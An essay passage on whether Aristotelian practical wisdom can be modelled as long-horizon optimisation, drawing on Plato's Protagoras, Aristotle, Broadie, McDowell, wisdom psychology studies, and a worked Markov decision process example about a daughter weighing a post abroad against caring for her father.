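# Whether Practical Wisdom Can Be Modelled as Long-Horizon Optimisation

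## The claim and three ways to understand it

Practical wisdom, or *phronesis* in Greek, is the settled ability to judge well what to do, with a true grasp of what matters in a human life. Most later accounts start from Aristotle's. People credit someone with practical wisdom when she gives good counsel about a marriage or a quarrel, knows when to drop a plan, and does not put a weekend's pleasure ahead of the next ten years. Optimisation means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated measure, within stated limits, as haulage firms do when they plan routes.

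Wise people take care over later years, which suggests a link between practical wisdom and long-horizon optimisation. Perhaps a wise person simply chooses whatever has the best total consequences over a long enough time, while a foolish person considers too little of the future or evaluates it badly. Philosophers have defended and attacked versions of this idea for some 2,400 years. If it is right, practical wisdom is long-horizon optimisation, and someone could in principle write it down, teach it as a technique or build it into a machine.

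### Plato's art of measurement

A famous early version comes near the end of Plato's *Protagoras*, here in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation. Socrates and Protagoras, a sophist (a travelling teacher who took fees), are discussing whether someone who knows what is best can still fail to do it. Most people think so, and say that pleasure "overcame" him. Socrates finds this explanation absurd, and argues roughly as follows.

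1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People condemn some pleasures of food, drink and sex, but only because disease and poverty follow. They praise surgery and military service, which hurt, only because health or the safety of cities follows.
2. A pleasure now and a pleasure later differ in nothing but amount. A person choosing should therefore act "like a practised weigher", put near and remote pleasures and pains in the same scales, and take the course with the better balance.
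3. If pleasure and good are the same thing, the man whom pleasure overcame did something bad because good overcame him. Socrates can make sense of that in only one way: the man accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
4. He did so because of an illusion. Things of one size look larger close up than far off, and pleasures do too.
5. An art of measurement would dispel the illusion by showing the true sizes. This art is a kind of knowledge, so the man's trouble was ignorance, and the art that "saves our life" is measurement.

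Suppose an evening's drinking brings 10 units of pleasure and the hangover brings 15 units of pain. A good measurer stays sober, because drinking would leave him 5 units worse off. But if tomorrow's hangover looks half its size because it is further away, the drinker counts it as 7.5 and orders another glass. A week earlier, when the pleasure and pain were both distant and looked about equally shrunken, he would have resolved not to drink, and the morning after he regrets it. Obdrzalek (2023), in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, uses this wavering to distinguish him from the plain glutton, whose valuations are wrong but steady. Socrates can accept that people act against an earlier, more considered judgment, even though he denies that anyone acts against his judgment of the moment.

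The argument depends on four assumptions besides the observation that near things look large: that only one kind of thing is good, that its amounts can be measured on one scale, that when a pleasure occurs makes no difference to its worth (a principle Henry Sidgwick later defended), and that a bad choice is always a miscalculation.

Interpreters have long disputed whether Socrates himself believes that pleasure is the only good, and many think he borrows the belief from the crowd in order to argue with it. Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, pleasure, and practical science in Plato's Protagoras*, instead questions the single scale. He argues that nothing in the dialogue requires one measure for all pleasures and that its arguments work without one. The two assumptions are independent. Someone might hold that only pleasures are good and still find no common unit for the pleasure of a meal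 and the pleasure of an old friend's company, or might put money, health and honour on one scale without thinking that any of them is pleasure. Davies (2018), in *The Measure of Pleasure*, suggests that Plato was responding to a proposal by the mathematician Eudoxus to measure pleasures by size, number and intensity, and that Plato either half understood it or saw at once that it would not work. The dialogue is therefore a weaker precedent for the modern optimiser than its reputation suggests, because an optimiser needs a rule for ranking totals and Plato may never have offered one.

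Obdrzalek uses the Stanford marshmallow experiments to illustrate a difficulty with the claim about miscalculation. Psychologists offered children between three and five a choice of one marshmallow now or two if they waited fifteen minutes. About a third held out. Many of the others hid their heads in their arms or pounded the floor with their feet before giving in, which is hard to explain if they had calculated that one marshmallow contains more pleasure than two. Several scholars conclude that Socrates must be assuming a non-rational desire that inflates whatever is close. Obdrzalek instead treats the error as intellectual, arguing that people picture a near pleasure more vividly, enjoy the anticipation more, and so overestimate what is coming. The difference matters beyond Plato because, if desire distorts our estimates, a person could know the true size of every pleasure and still need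 to train her appetites before she chose well. A model that consisted only of measurement would omit that training.

### What an optimiser is

An optimiser is anything that picks the highest-scoring option from a set. To describe one, a modeller has to state the options, the objective (the measure used to score them), the limits that rule some options out, and the horizon (how far into the future consequences count).

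A farmer's well holds 100 units of water. Rain adds 10 units a year, but if she empties the well, salt seeps in and ruins it permanently. Each unit of water grows a tonne of grain. She can either drain the well this year or pump each year only what the rain replaces. Her objective is to maximise total tonnes of grain, within the limits of what her pump can lift and what the law lets her take. Over one year, draining yields 100 tonnes and restraint yields 10. The plans tie at ten years, and over thirty years restraint yields 300 tonnes while draining still yields 100. Her arithmetic is correct in each case. Restraint looks wise over the longer horizon, but she had to choose that horizon herself, just as she had to decide to count grain.

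Plato's weigher counts pleasures and pains in his own life. Some recent versions of the idea also focus on the person's own good. In *Taking the Long View* (2026), a Buddhist talk, discernment begins when a person asks which of her actions will lead to her long-term welfare and happiness. Other versions consider other people's good as well as the long term. *Hybrid Reasoning Systems That Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence* (2025) gives an openly simplified account of wisdom as concern for effects beyond short-term goals, with a balance between individual and social benefit and some humility about one's own thinking.

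In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) sets out the boldest version of the claim in order to reject it. This version, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, holds that wisdom is nothing more than sufficient intelligence. On this view, a clever enough agent will look far ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect how well it achieves whatever goal it has. Chang replies that an agent using its intelligence takes a goal as given, whereas being wise requires asking whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. A perfect optimiser told to make paperclips would turn everything into paperclips, and greater skill at the task would give it no reason to stop.

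His opening example supports his claim less well. A patient with back pain takes painkillers, feels better and lets the underlying injury get worse. An optimiser whose objective was lifelong health would have sent him to a doctor, so a longer horizon and a better objective would correct the mistake without any further faculty. The paperclip case is harder to explain this way. A defender of the optimisation model might treat choosing a goal as one more choice, with its own options and scores, but would then have to explain where those scores come from, which is the same question one level up.

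### Procedure, standard and representation

The claim that practical wisdom can be modelled as long-horizon optimisation could mean that wise people think by optimising over the long term, that such optimisation makes their choices right, or only that their choices fit the pattern it would produce. An argument that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

Understood as a claim about procedure, the claim is that wise people decide by listing the options, tracing the consequences far ahead, adding up the good and the bad, and choosing the best option. Evidence that people of recognised good judgment do not reason this way, or that they choose worse when they try, would refute it. Few have defended the procedure in a strict form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* collects disclaimers from even the classical utilitarians, who held that the right act is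 the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone. Jeremy Bentham, who devised a calculus of pleasures, did not expect it to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment".

Most of them offered a standard, which states what makes a choice right but leaves open how a person should reach it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to argue that practical difficulties in applying the theory do not count against it as an account of what makes acts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics although she computes no forces before the shot. It also gives the example of investing, where total return is the test of a good investment, but an investor who chases the highest return may do worse than one who buys an index fund and leaves it alone. On this view, a wise person might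 rely only on habit, affection and a few rules of thumb, and her choices would still be wise because they tend to have the best long-run results. Nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act, but that is no objection to the standard. To describe an ability, the claim must also require the wise person to choose the best option reliably, since a fool can choose it by luck.

To refute the standard, a critic needs a case in which the option with the best total consequences is plainly not the wise one. In the best-known of many such cases in moral philosophy, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. Killing him would have better total consequences, but most people find the act abominable. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should kill the visitor and distrust the intuition against it. Others change how outcomes are scored so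 that refusing scores highest. They count a killing as worse than a death, or as especially bad from the point of view of the person who would commit it.

Repairs of this sort lead towards the weakest claim, on which optimisation is only a representation. The modeller describes a person's choices as if they maximised something, whatever goes on in her mind. As Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, we can assign scores to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. One of the axioms is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

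A representation fails when no numbers fit the person's preferences. Buchak uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. Home would have to score above Rome, Rome above the mountains, and the mountains above home, which is impossible. For Maurice, though, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and listing the two separately removes the circle. This seems right because Maurice seems perfectly sensible, but a modeller who may split outcomes as finely as he likes can fit numbers to anyone, however erratic, so we learn nothing about a person from the fit.

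Buchak therefore wants a restriction on splitting outcomes. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. That restriction is awkward here, because knowing which differences are worth caring about is a large part of what people mean by wisdom, and the modeller would need that knowledge before starting. Even a fair fit establishes little by itself, since a consistent miser is as easy to represent as a consistent sage. The claim becomes interesting and open to refutation only when the modeller fixes in advance how outcomes may differ, because a critic could then look for wise choices that break the axioms.

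### Whether one theory can do all the work

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez drew a similar division within decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. According to Buchak's (2009) review, he distinguished using the theory to guide one's own action, to assess whether someone has chosen rationally, and to explain and predict what people do. Guidance corresponds to a procedure and assessment to a standard. Explanation and prediction come closest to a representation, though an explanation, unlike a bare representation, has to get the person's beliefs and desires right. Bermúdez argued that no single way of filling in the theory's details serves all these purposes.

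One of his test cases is the drinker again. He would like to go to the bar and stay sober, but he knows that once there he will want to drink. A "sophisticated" chooser plans around what he will want later and stays at home. A "resolute" chooser goes and sticks to his decision. Resoluteness makes good sense to an observer who looks at the man's life as a whole, but it is less use to the man at the bar. Either his present wishes include keeping to the plan, in which case he is doing what he now prefers, or they do not, and it is hard to see what would move him. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, describes this as a clash between assessing choices and guiding them, because improving the theory for one purpose damages it for the other.

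He went further and argued that guiding action and assessing it are inseparable, so a theory that cannot do the first cannot do the second. If that is true, the golfer example does not help, and a proof that nobody can calculate long-run consequences would rule out optimisation as a standard as well as a procedure. Buchak is not convinced. Observers judge many things that a person could not have deliberated about, such as whether she framed her problem sensibly or overlooked an option. A theory could be sound for judging these things and still be useless for making the decision. For practical wisdom her answer seems the better one, since people do call someone unwise for never noticing that she could have apologised. But it raises a problem for the optimiser, because framing the problem and noticing the options come before any maximising.

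### What calculation would leave for wisdom

Chappell (2022), reviewing David Wiggins's *Needs, Values, Truth*, objects to every calculating account of practical reason since the *Protagoras*. If such an account were correct, there would be true answers about what to do, but finding them would take only the relevant information and some arithmetic, not wisdom. Wiggins wrote in 1978 that no adequate theory can treat the concerns a person brings to a situation as "a closed, complete, consistent system", and Chappell thinks this openness leaves room for wisdom.

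The challenge is a direct objection to optimisation as a procedure. Someone who accepts optimisation only as a standard can reply that wisdom is the skill of choosing well without calculating, like the golfer's skill. This reply works as long as there is a settled score for the skill to track. If Wiggins is right that a person's concerns are never complete, the score has gaps where "the best total consequences" does not yet pick out any option. A modeller could still fit numbers to the wise person's choices afterwards, but those numbers were not available when the wise person was choosing.

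Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, suggests what fills the gaps. Sometimes we deliberate about how to cause a result that is already fixed, as when a cold man looks for a cloak. At other times we look for something that would itself count as achieving the end, in whole or part. Wiggins reads Aristotle as making it the task of practical wisdom to discover and specify the end. A father whose fifteen-year-old has just slammed the door may know his child thoroughly and predict quite well the effect of anything he could say. He wants to be a good father, but he still has to work out what that means this evening.

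## Saying what practical wisdom is

A modeller who wants to know whether an optimiser could do what this father does first needs a description of what he does that does not already treat him as an optimiser. Economists meet the same problem when they call their models of choice approximations. Yuengert (2012), in *Approximating Prudence*, points out that calling a model an approximation means little until someone says what it approximates. Economists who never ask tend to assume that real choice is a more complex version of the model, in which people maximise a longer list of satisfactions under a longer list of limits. They then overlook whatever does not fit that picture.

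Suppose a model predicts that a widow will sell her large house, because a flat would save her money and work. She stays, so the modeller adds a term for her love of the garden. The next spring she hands the garden over to a neighbour, and he adds another term for the neighbour's company. The fit improves each time, but he never has reason to consider that she may still be finding out what sort of life she wants now. Yuengert calls this danger "converging to the wrong asymptote", since a curve can get steadily closer to a line that is in the wrong place.

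When Yuengert, an economist, first read Aristotle's remark that ethics allows only limited precision, he thought a roomful of his colleagues could model anything important in human behaviour within a month or two. He still thinks critics underrate economics, which has produced serious work on inner conflict and the limits of rationality. But he distinguishes two reasons a model might leave something out. A trade economist may ignore transport costs to keep the model simple, and could easily add them later. Other omissions might be permanent, because no objective and set of limits, however elaborate, could express what is missing. Economists need an independent account of choice to compare with their models so that they can tell the two kinds of omission apart, and Yuengert uses Aristotle's.

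Yuengert chooses Aristotle's account partly because nobody can state it fully in formal terms. A defender of optimisation could fairly object that every formal model falls short of such a benchmark from the start. Aristotle's account therefore needs independent support, either from arguments that wisdom really has the features he describes or from evidence that other people recognise them.

### Aristotle's account

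In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". The requirement that this state be "true" is demanding. Someone who plans flawlessly for a life of revenge lacks practical wisdom, because he is wrong about what is worth having.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from theoretical wisdom, which concerns abstract and unchanging things, and from craft, which is skill in making things. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, say that excellence in a craft lies in the product, while excellence in practical wisdom lies in the thinking and acting themselves. We can judge a potter by her pots without asking why she made them. But two men may help a charity equally, one to show off and the other out of generosity,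 and only the generous man has acted well. A ship's captain or a general also has skills that no manual covers, so the lack of a rulebook does not distinguish practical wisdom from craft.

The contrast between practical wisdom and cleverness matters most for modelling practical wisdom as optimisation. Cleverness is the ability to work out and do whatever achieves a given goal. Aristotle praises it when the goal is fine and calls it unscrupulousness when the goal is base. An optimiser is a good model of cleverness because it also takes its goal as given. A simple proposal, then, is that practical wisdom is cleverness plus the right objective.

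In *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, Hacker-Wright (2023) argues that such a model would still leave out a person's understanding of why she acts as she does. Suppose a five-dollar bill is floating in water full of sharks, and two people stay on the beach. One simply prefers safety to five dollars. The other understands that a human life, hers or anyone's, is worth more than five dollars. They behave alike, and the same scores would represent both of them. But because the second person understands why she is staying, she can see when she should go in, for instance if a bandit will kill her friend unless he gets that particular bill. A modeller could give the first person a new score for that case, but whoever chose the score would be using the understanding that the first person lacks.

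Practical wisdom also has to recognise particulars, because people act in particular situations. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He adds that the young can excel at mathematics but do not seem to be practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience, which takes time to gain.

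In *The Labors of Wisdom*, Jagannathan (2017) treats experience as knowledge of what is usually true, such as that a friend in trouble usually wants company before advice. A decent person can usually act well on this knowledge. A wise person also understands what makes generosity or courage worthwhile, which guides her in situations her experience doesn't cover. Aristotle also recognises a lesser ability, comprehension, which lets someone see afterwards that another person's decision was right. A modeller who fits scores to wise people's past choices has at best something like comprehension.

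### Whether a wise person needs a plan for life

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that everyone who can live by his own choice should set himself an aim for living well, such as honour, wealth or education, and look to it in everything he does, and that failing to do so is a mark of great folly. Some readers have concluded that a wise person has an overall picture of the good life and works out from it what to do. Sarah Broadie called this the "Grand End" view, and John McDowell called it the "blueprint". According to Hacker-Wright's account of the dispute, the picture has to be explicit and comprehensive, and people must be able to check whether it is correct without looking at particular decisions. John Cooper's version is a list of ends with weights or principles for ordering them, which an optimiser could use almost unchanged.

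Suppose a woman makes such a plan for her 20 free hours a week. She has three ends, which Hacker-Wright takes from his own life: raising children, writing philosophy and composing music. Her plan gives an hour with the children 5 points, an hour of philosophy 3 and an hour of music 2. She gets the highest total, 100 points, by spending all 20 hours on the children. But she would then abandon philosophy and music, and it may not even help the children, if the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott was right that they need good-enough parents rather than ideal ones.

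The modeller can repair the plan by making each further hour on the same activity count for less. If the value of an activity is its weight times the square root of the hours spent on it, the best division gives the children about thirteen hours, philosophy five and music two. This looks much more sensible, but the modeller chose the square root for convenience, and a different curve would give a different division. To follow such a plan, the woman would need to know the right curves as well as the right weights, and few parents could say what a fourteenth hour with their children is worth.

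Broadie concedes that the Grand End view, as she describes it, goes beyond what anyone would squarely attribute to Aristotle. Her objections still matter for anyone who wants to turn practical wisdom into a weighted plan. She first argues that the view is too demanding, because a wise person would have to be a philosopher or have absorbed what philosophers teach. Rosalind Hursthouse agrees that people can be truly virtuous without having spent "clockable hours" thinking about what happiness is. This objection counts against the plan as a procedure wise people follow when they deliberate, but not as a standard for judging their choices.

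Broadie's complaint about false prescriptions is also a problem for the standard. Anyone who pursued the same good result on every occasion would sometimes have to do something unjust to get it, and a wise person would give up the result instead. The optimiser can respond by writing justice into the limits, so that unjust options are never available. McDowell and Hursthouse doubt that anyone could write such limits correctly, because even the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Jagannathan gives an example in the spirit of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The fact that someone is my sister is usually a reason to help her, but it is a reason not to help her when she applies for a job and I can influence the appointment.

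Even if the modeller added the exceptions one by one, someone would still have to recognise that a case falls under a rule or an exception, and a further rule for recognising cases would itself need applying. McDowell supports this point with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to continue a series by adding 2 does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. More instructions may not help, since he could take those in an unexpected way too. McDowell concludes that when people continue the series correctly, we should not imagine a mechanism inside them that already contains all the later steps. He thinks a wise person's idea of how to live may likewise not exist apart from her ability to see what each situation calls for. In a hard case, she may only be able to ask "But don't you see?" once she has no more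 arguments to give.

The pupil's case doesn't show that virtue has no code. "Add 2" is as exact as a rule can be, so the same reasoning would show that arithmetic has no code either. McDowell does remove one reason for believing that wise people must be following a code. Whether anyone could write one depends on how irregular ethics is, and Jagannathan thinks McDowell exaggerates the irregularity.

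Jagannathan argues that McDowell and Wiggins present a false choice between having no real moral rules and following rules inflexibly. He also thinks McDowell confuses precepts with descriptions of how people regularly behave. Unlike a description of someone's habits, a precept can guide her. For example, someone who keeps putting off a present because she cannot find the right one may benefit from the thought that a gift need not be perfect to be given well. Using that thought shows that she understands generosity. Precepts also let people pass on what they have learned. Aristotle advises listening to what older and experienced people say even when they cannot explain it. Jagannathan accepts that explanations come to an end, but not that they end in a special moral perception that nobody can question. A listener who fails to "see" may not have appreciated the considerations in front of him.

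None of this saves the blueprint, because Jagannathan's precepts have exceptions and take judgment to apply, and he too rejects the idea of an algorithm for decisions. So a written formula for wise choice seems unattainable whichever side is right. But a score need not come from a formula. An experienced wine judge can give one wine 88 and another 91 without any rule that produces those numbers. If a wise person could score her options this way, an optimiser could pick the highest-scoring one, but only the scoring would require wisdom.

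### Guidance over a whole life

In place of the blueprint, Broadie describes someone with an ordinary aim, such as gaining a degree, making useful contacts or making a fortune, who asks whether it is right to pursue that aim in these circumstances. Hacker-Wright objects that this account risks making a wise person too passive, as if she only reacted to what each situation offered. He also notes that making a fortune is a large aim that could take a lifetime and much calculation. If wise people can have aims of that size, it seems arbitrary to deny that they can think about their lives as a whole.

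His main example comes from Augustine's *Confessions*. At 31, Augustine is walking through Milan, anxious about a speech praising the emperor in which he will have to lie, when he meets a drunken beggar who is enjoying himself. Augustine reflects that the beggar is happier than he is. The beggar also earned his wine by wishing people good day, while Augustine is seeking a reputation by lying. Augustine makes no forecast and assigns no weights, and he thinks no more technically than anyone with doubts about a career. But he is judging a way of life that stretches indefinitely ahead of him, and the encounter starts a series of reflections that lead him to give it up.

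Hacker-Wright concludes that practical wisdom guides action over a whole life without a weighted plan. Its aims are mostly activities, like being a parent, which a person never quite finishes and comes to understand better by doing them. She can forgo throwing a party that would please a friend to save for a university course, but she may not leave a debt unpaid to do so. Following Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher of action, Hacker-Wright also says that such aims seldom determine what to do at a given moment. For example, a scholar can reasonably choose music over an unfinished paper on each of thirty evenings and still have acted irrationally by the deadline.

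On this account, wisdom lies between two failings. A fool has no continuing aims and drifts from one pursuit to the next, though he may be clever at each. A rigid person has a good aim but cannot put it aside when something else needs doing. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, some seminary students on their way to give a talk walked past a stranger in need. Hacker-Wright suggests they may have been rigid rather than unkind.

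Hacker-Wright accepts that practical wisdom has a long horizon but rejects the claim that it is optimisation. The Augustine example supports the long horizon well, since nobody could understand that episode as a response to one afternoon. The case against optimisation is less secure, because a modeller might describe the scholar's problem as doing enough of each activity by certain dates, and an optimiser can handle limits of that kind. The modeller would then need to know how much is enough, which the parent in Hacker-Wright's example finds out only by raising the children.

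### What people count as wise

Aristotle and his modern followers might be describing an ideal that nobody else recognises, so it helps to know what other people regard as good judgment. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) compared what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable". In one study, 241 online workers rated how well various descriptions fitted a rational person and a reasonable person. They saw the rational person as searching through all the alternatives for the best one, and the reasonable person as more willing to accept one that is good enough.

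The difference also appeared when people thought about economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept the offer. Across three experiments, participants expected reasonable players to share 7 to 20% more on average than rational ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable player to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational player to. But participants distinguished being reasonable from being kind. In a related experiment, they thought it was reasonable but not kind to stop cooperating with someone who had just refused to cooperate.

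The researchers repeated parts of this work with about 600 people in Pakistan. Street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter expected reasonable people to share clearly more than rational ones. Among bank employees, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These results do not show that ordinary people reject optimisation as a picture of good judgment. The researchers asked about reasonable people, not wise ones, although the University of Waterloo's page about the project, *Folk Theories of Sound Judgement*, connects the work with Aristotle's practical wisdom. The rational player that participants imagined was also selfish, whereas an optimiser whose objective included the stranger's good might well give away half the money. The finding about searching for the best option is more relevant, but it is evidence only against optimisation as a procedure.

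In *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem*, Grossmann (2026) illustrates the bad procedure with his own behaviour as a "horrible maximizer" who might walk five kilometres to the highest-rated coffee shop and arrive too hungry and tired to enjoy it. If his objective had counted the walk, he would have chosen a nearby shop, but to set that objective he would first have had to judge what mattered that morning.

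Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked people about wisdom directly. They recruited 16 samples of people who were easy to reach, so the samples do not represent whole countries. Participants compared ten individuals in pairs, including a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and themselves, each facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. For each pair, they said who would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings. They then rated how wise each individual was.

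Two dimensions accounted for the comparisons. The first, "reflective orientation", covers thinking before acting, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The second, "socio-emotional awareness", covers attention to feelings and to other people's perspectives, and recognising that one might be wrong. Reflective orientation correlated with wisdom ratings at 0.47 and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who seemed high on one usually seemed high on the other. When the researchers separated the two statistically, greater socio-emotional awareness was associated with slightly lower wisdom ratings for people who seemed unreflective and slightly higher ratings for those who seemed most reflective. Participants thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher was more aware of others, but they rated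 the scientist wiser.

The same two dimensions appeared in all eight cultural regions that the researchers compared. This partly supports the optimisation model, since careful and controlled thinking is the part of wisdom that such a model captures most easily. But participants gave the highest ratings only to people who also seemed attentive to others.

These ratings show whom people call wise, and people can be mistaken. Participants rated female figures slightly less reflective than male ones, probably because of prejudice. Rudnev and colleagues also conclude only that there are at least two dimensions, because a different list of characteristics might have revealed more. The ratings still help in checking whether a model captures wisdom. If a model implied that nearly everyone whom people around the world regard as wise was foolish, it would probably be a model of something else.

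### Measuring wisdom and patience

Kristjánsson and colleagues have tried to make Aristotle's account precise enough for psychologists to measure. In their four-part model, a wise person notices what matters ethically in a situation, brings her emotions into line with what she understands, and can decide between conflicting considerations, such as honesty and loyalty to a friend. She also has a general understanding of what makes a life go well. They call this a "blueprint", by which they mean background understanding that helps to motivate her, not a plan from which she could deduce what to do. Aristotle described an ideal that hardly anyone reaches, whereas they treat wisdom as a matter of degree. They also say that no algorithm could replace practical wisdom, but they build this claim into their concept of it, so their model is not independent evidence for the claim.

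Researchers disagree about whether these parts belong together. Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, compare the four-part model with one that treats practical wisdom as a single kind of expertise and courage as the name for that expertise in a particular area. The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that one trait could perform so many functions. Defenders of the four-part model reply that a decathlon is more than its ten events. The dispute matters for a modeller because, if wisdom has separate parts, an optimiser might reproduce the weighing of conflicting considerations without the noticing and the emotions.

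It is also unclear how stable a person's wisdom is. Grossmann reports that people easily see several sides of a friend's conflict, but in a similar conflict of their own can think only of why the other person is wrong. Psychologists have often assumed that wisdom is one stable trait that shows itself in the same way across situations. *Wisdom Reconsidered*, by Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, describes this assumption as largely untested and examines it by following a group of North Americans for a year. Questionnaires that ask people how wise they are in general have obvious weaknesses. In the twelve-country study, participants rated themselves as more socio-emotionally aware than most of the other figures. *Navigating the unknown*, a 2026 review, also stresses the limits of such questionnaires and describes progress in assessing how people handle specific situations.

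The most useful evidence on the claim about long horizons would come from a study that measured both wisdom and patience, meaning willingness to wait for a larger reward, but no published study appears to have done this. *Wisdom in time*, a 2025 review, finds a broader gap of the same kind: almost every theory of wisdom treats time as essential, but many conclusions about how wisdom develops rest on data from a single moment. *Aging and wisdom* argues that wisdom is connected with patience because people need wisdom to make good plans for their lives, and such plans often involve giving up something now for a later benefit, as when someone earns little for several years in order to study.

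Some researchers have used age as a substitute for wisdom. Texas A&M's *Researchers Find That Wisdom Really Does Come With Age* reports an experiment in which older adults considered the long-term value of their choices, while younger adults tended to choose immediate benefits. The experiment did not measure wisdom. Even the link between age and patience is uncertain. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2024), in *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting*, cite an analysis of earlier studies that found no age difference in how much people discount delayed rewards. In their own study, the result depended on income, with no age difference among people whose households earned more than $80,000.

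Patience has a better-established connection with intelligence. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes an analysis of 24 studies in which more intelligent people discounted future rewards less. The correlation was modest, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. It also fits Aristotle's distinction, because looking far ahead may be part of cleverness, which a swindler can have without practical wisdom.

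### What a model has to reproduce

A model of practical wisdom should therefore reproduce at least these features:

- a true view of what is worth having, as well as skill in getting it
- the ability to work out what a vague end requires in a particular case
- attention to details that matter, including details that nobody listed in advance
- use of experience and precepts, with a sense of when they do not apply
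- good judgment when valuable things conflict
- refusal to use some means, however good the result
- fitting emotions and attention to other people's perspectives
- commitment to aims over a whole life, with readiness to revise them or set them aside

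## Writing a choice as an optimisation problem

A wise person's commitments span her whole life, so a model of her has to cover a long series of choices, each changing what she can do next. The standard tool for this is the Markov decision process. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from experience which actions bring the highest score.

### States, actions and rewards

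A Markov decision process has five parts:

- states, the situations a person could be in
- actions, the things she can do in each state
- transition chances, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another
- a reward, which is a number for how good it is to take a given action in a given state
- a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is the share of its weight that a reward keeps when it comes one step later

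The word "Markov" means that the present state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. The farmer with the well can use a Markov model because what she can pump depends on how much water is left, not on which year's rain it came from.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. To score a policy, the modeller adds up the rewards it brings, shrinking the later ones:

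V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ is next year's, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 this year, 9 next year and 8.1 the year after. When chance affects what happens, V is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

The discount factor, γ, also sets a rough horizon. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. People therefore describe these factors as having horizons of about 10 and 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and when γ is 0.9 they supply about 35% of the total. When γ is 1, every reward counts in full however late it comes, and the modeller usually needs a final step to keep the sum finite.

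Comparing whole plans one at a time soon becomes impractical. Two possible actions a year for 25 years already make more than 33 million plans. The Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s, reduces the problem to single steps:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the best total she can get from state s onwards. To find it, the modeller takes each action a and adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states s′ that might follow. The highest of these totals is V(s). V appears on both sides of the equation, but this is not circular when there is a last year, because the modeller can find the values for that year first and then work back year by year to the present.

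### A daughter and her father

A woman of 40 has the offer of a post abroad. Her father is frail and lives near her. If she goes, her work will be worth 10 a year for 25 years. If she stays, her work will be worth 6 a year for 25 years, and caring for her father will be worth another 12 a year for the 8 years he has left. With a discount factor of 1, the totals are:

- going: 25 × 10 = 250
- staying: (25 × 6) + (8 × 12) = 246

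An optimiser would tell her to go, by a margin of 4.

The Bellman equation gives the same answer by working backwards from her last working year, which is worth 6 if she stays at home. At 48, when her father has just died, she has 17 such years left, worth 102. Each of the eight years before that adds 18, so staying is worth 246 at 40. That is 18 this year and 228 afterwards, while going is worth 10 this year and 240 afterwards. Going therefore has the higher total, 250, but she would stay if she looked only one year ahead.

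All these numbers are assumed. Nobody has measured the worth of a year with a frail father, and a small change in that value could reverse the result. If caring were worth 13 a year, staying would win by 254 to 250. The other details are assumed too. If her father had a one-in-eight chance of dying each year, instead of exactly eight years to live, she could expect about 7.7 years of caring for him before she retired, and staying would score about 243.

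The example also assumes that the post is open only now. If she could take it up at 48, she could have eight years at home worth 18 each and then 17 years abroad worth 10 each, for a total of 314, far more than either original option. A friend would therefore help her more by asking whether the post could wait than by checking the addition.

### What entitles a modeller to use numbers

Decision theorists usually treat the scores as a summary of a person's preferences among gambles, and do not claim to have a unit for measuring the value of a year spent caring for one's father. In the daughter's case, a year at home with her father scores 18, a year abroad 10, and a year at home after his death 6. These scores imply that she would be equally content with a guaranteed year abroad and with a gamble offering a one-in-three chance of a year at home with him and a two-in-three chance of a year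 at home without him, since a third of 18 plus two thirds of 6 is 10. If she would accept the gamble only at better odds, the modeller has the wrong scores.

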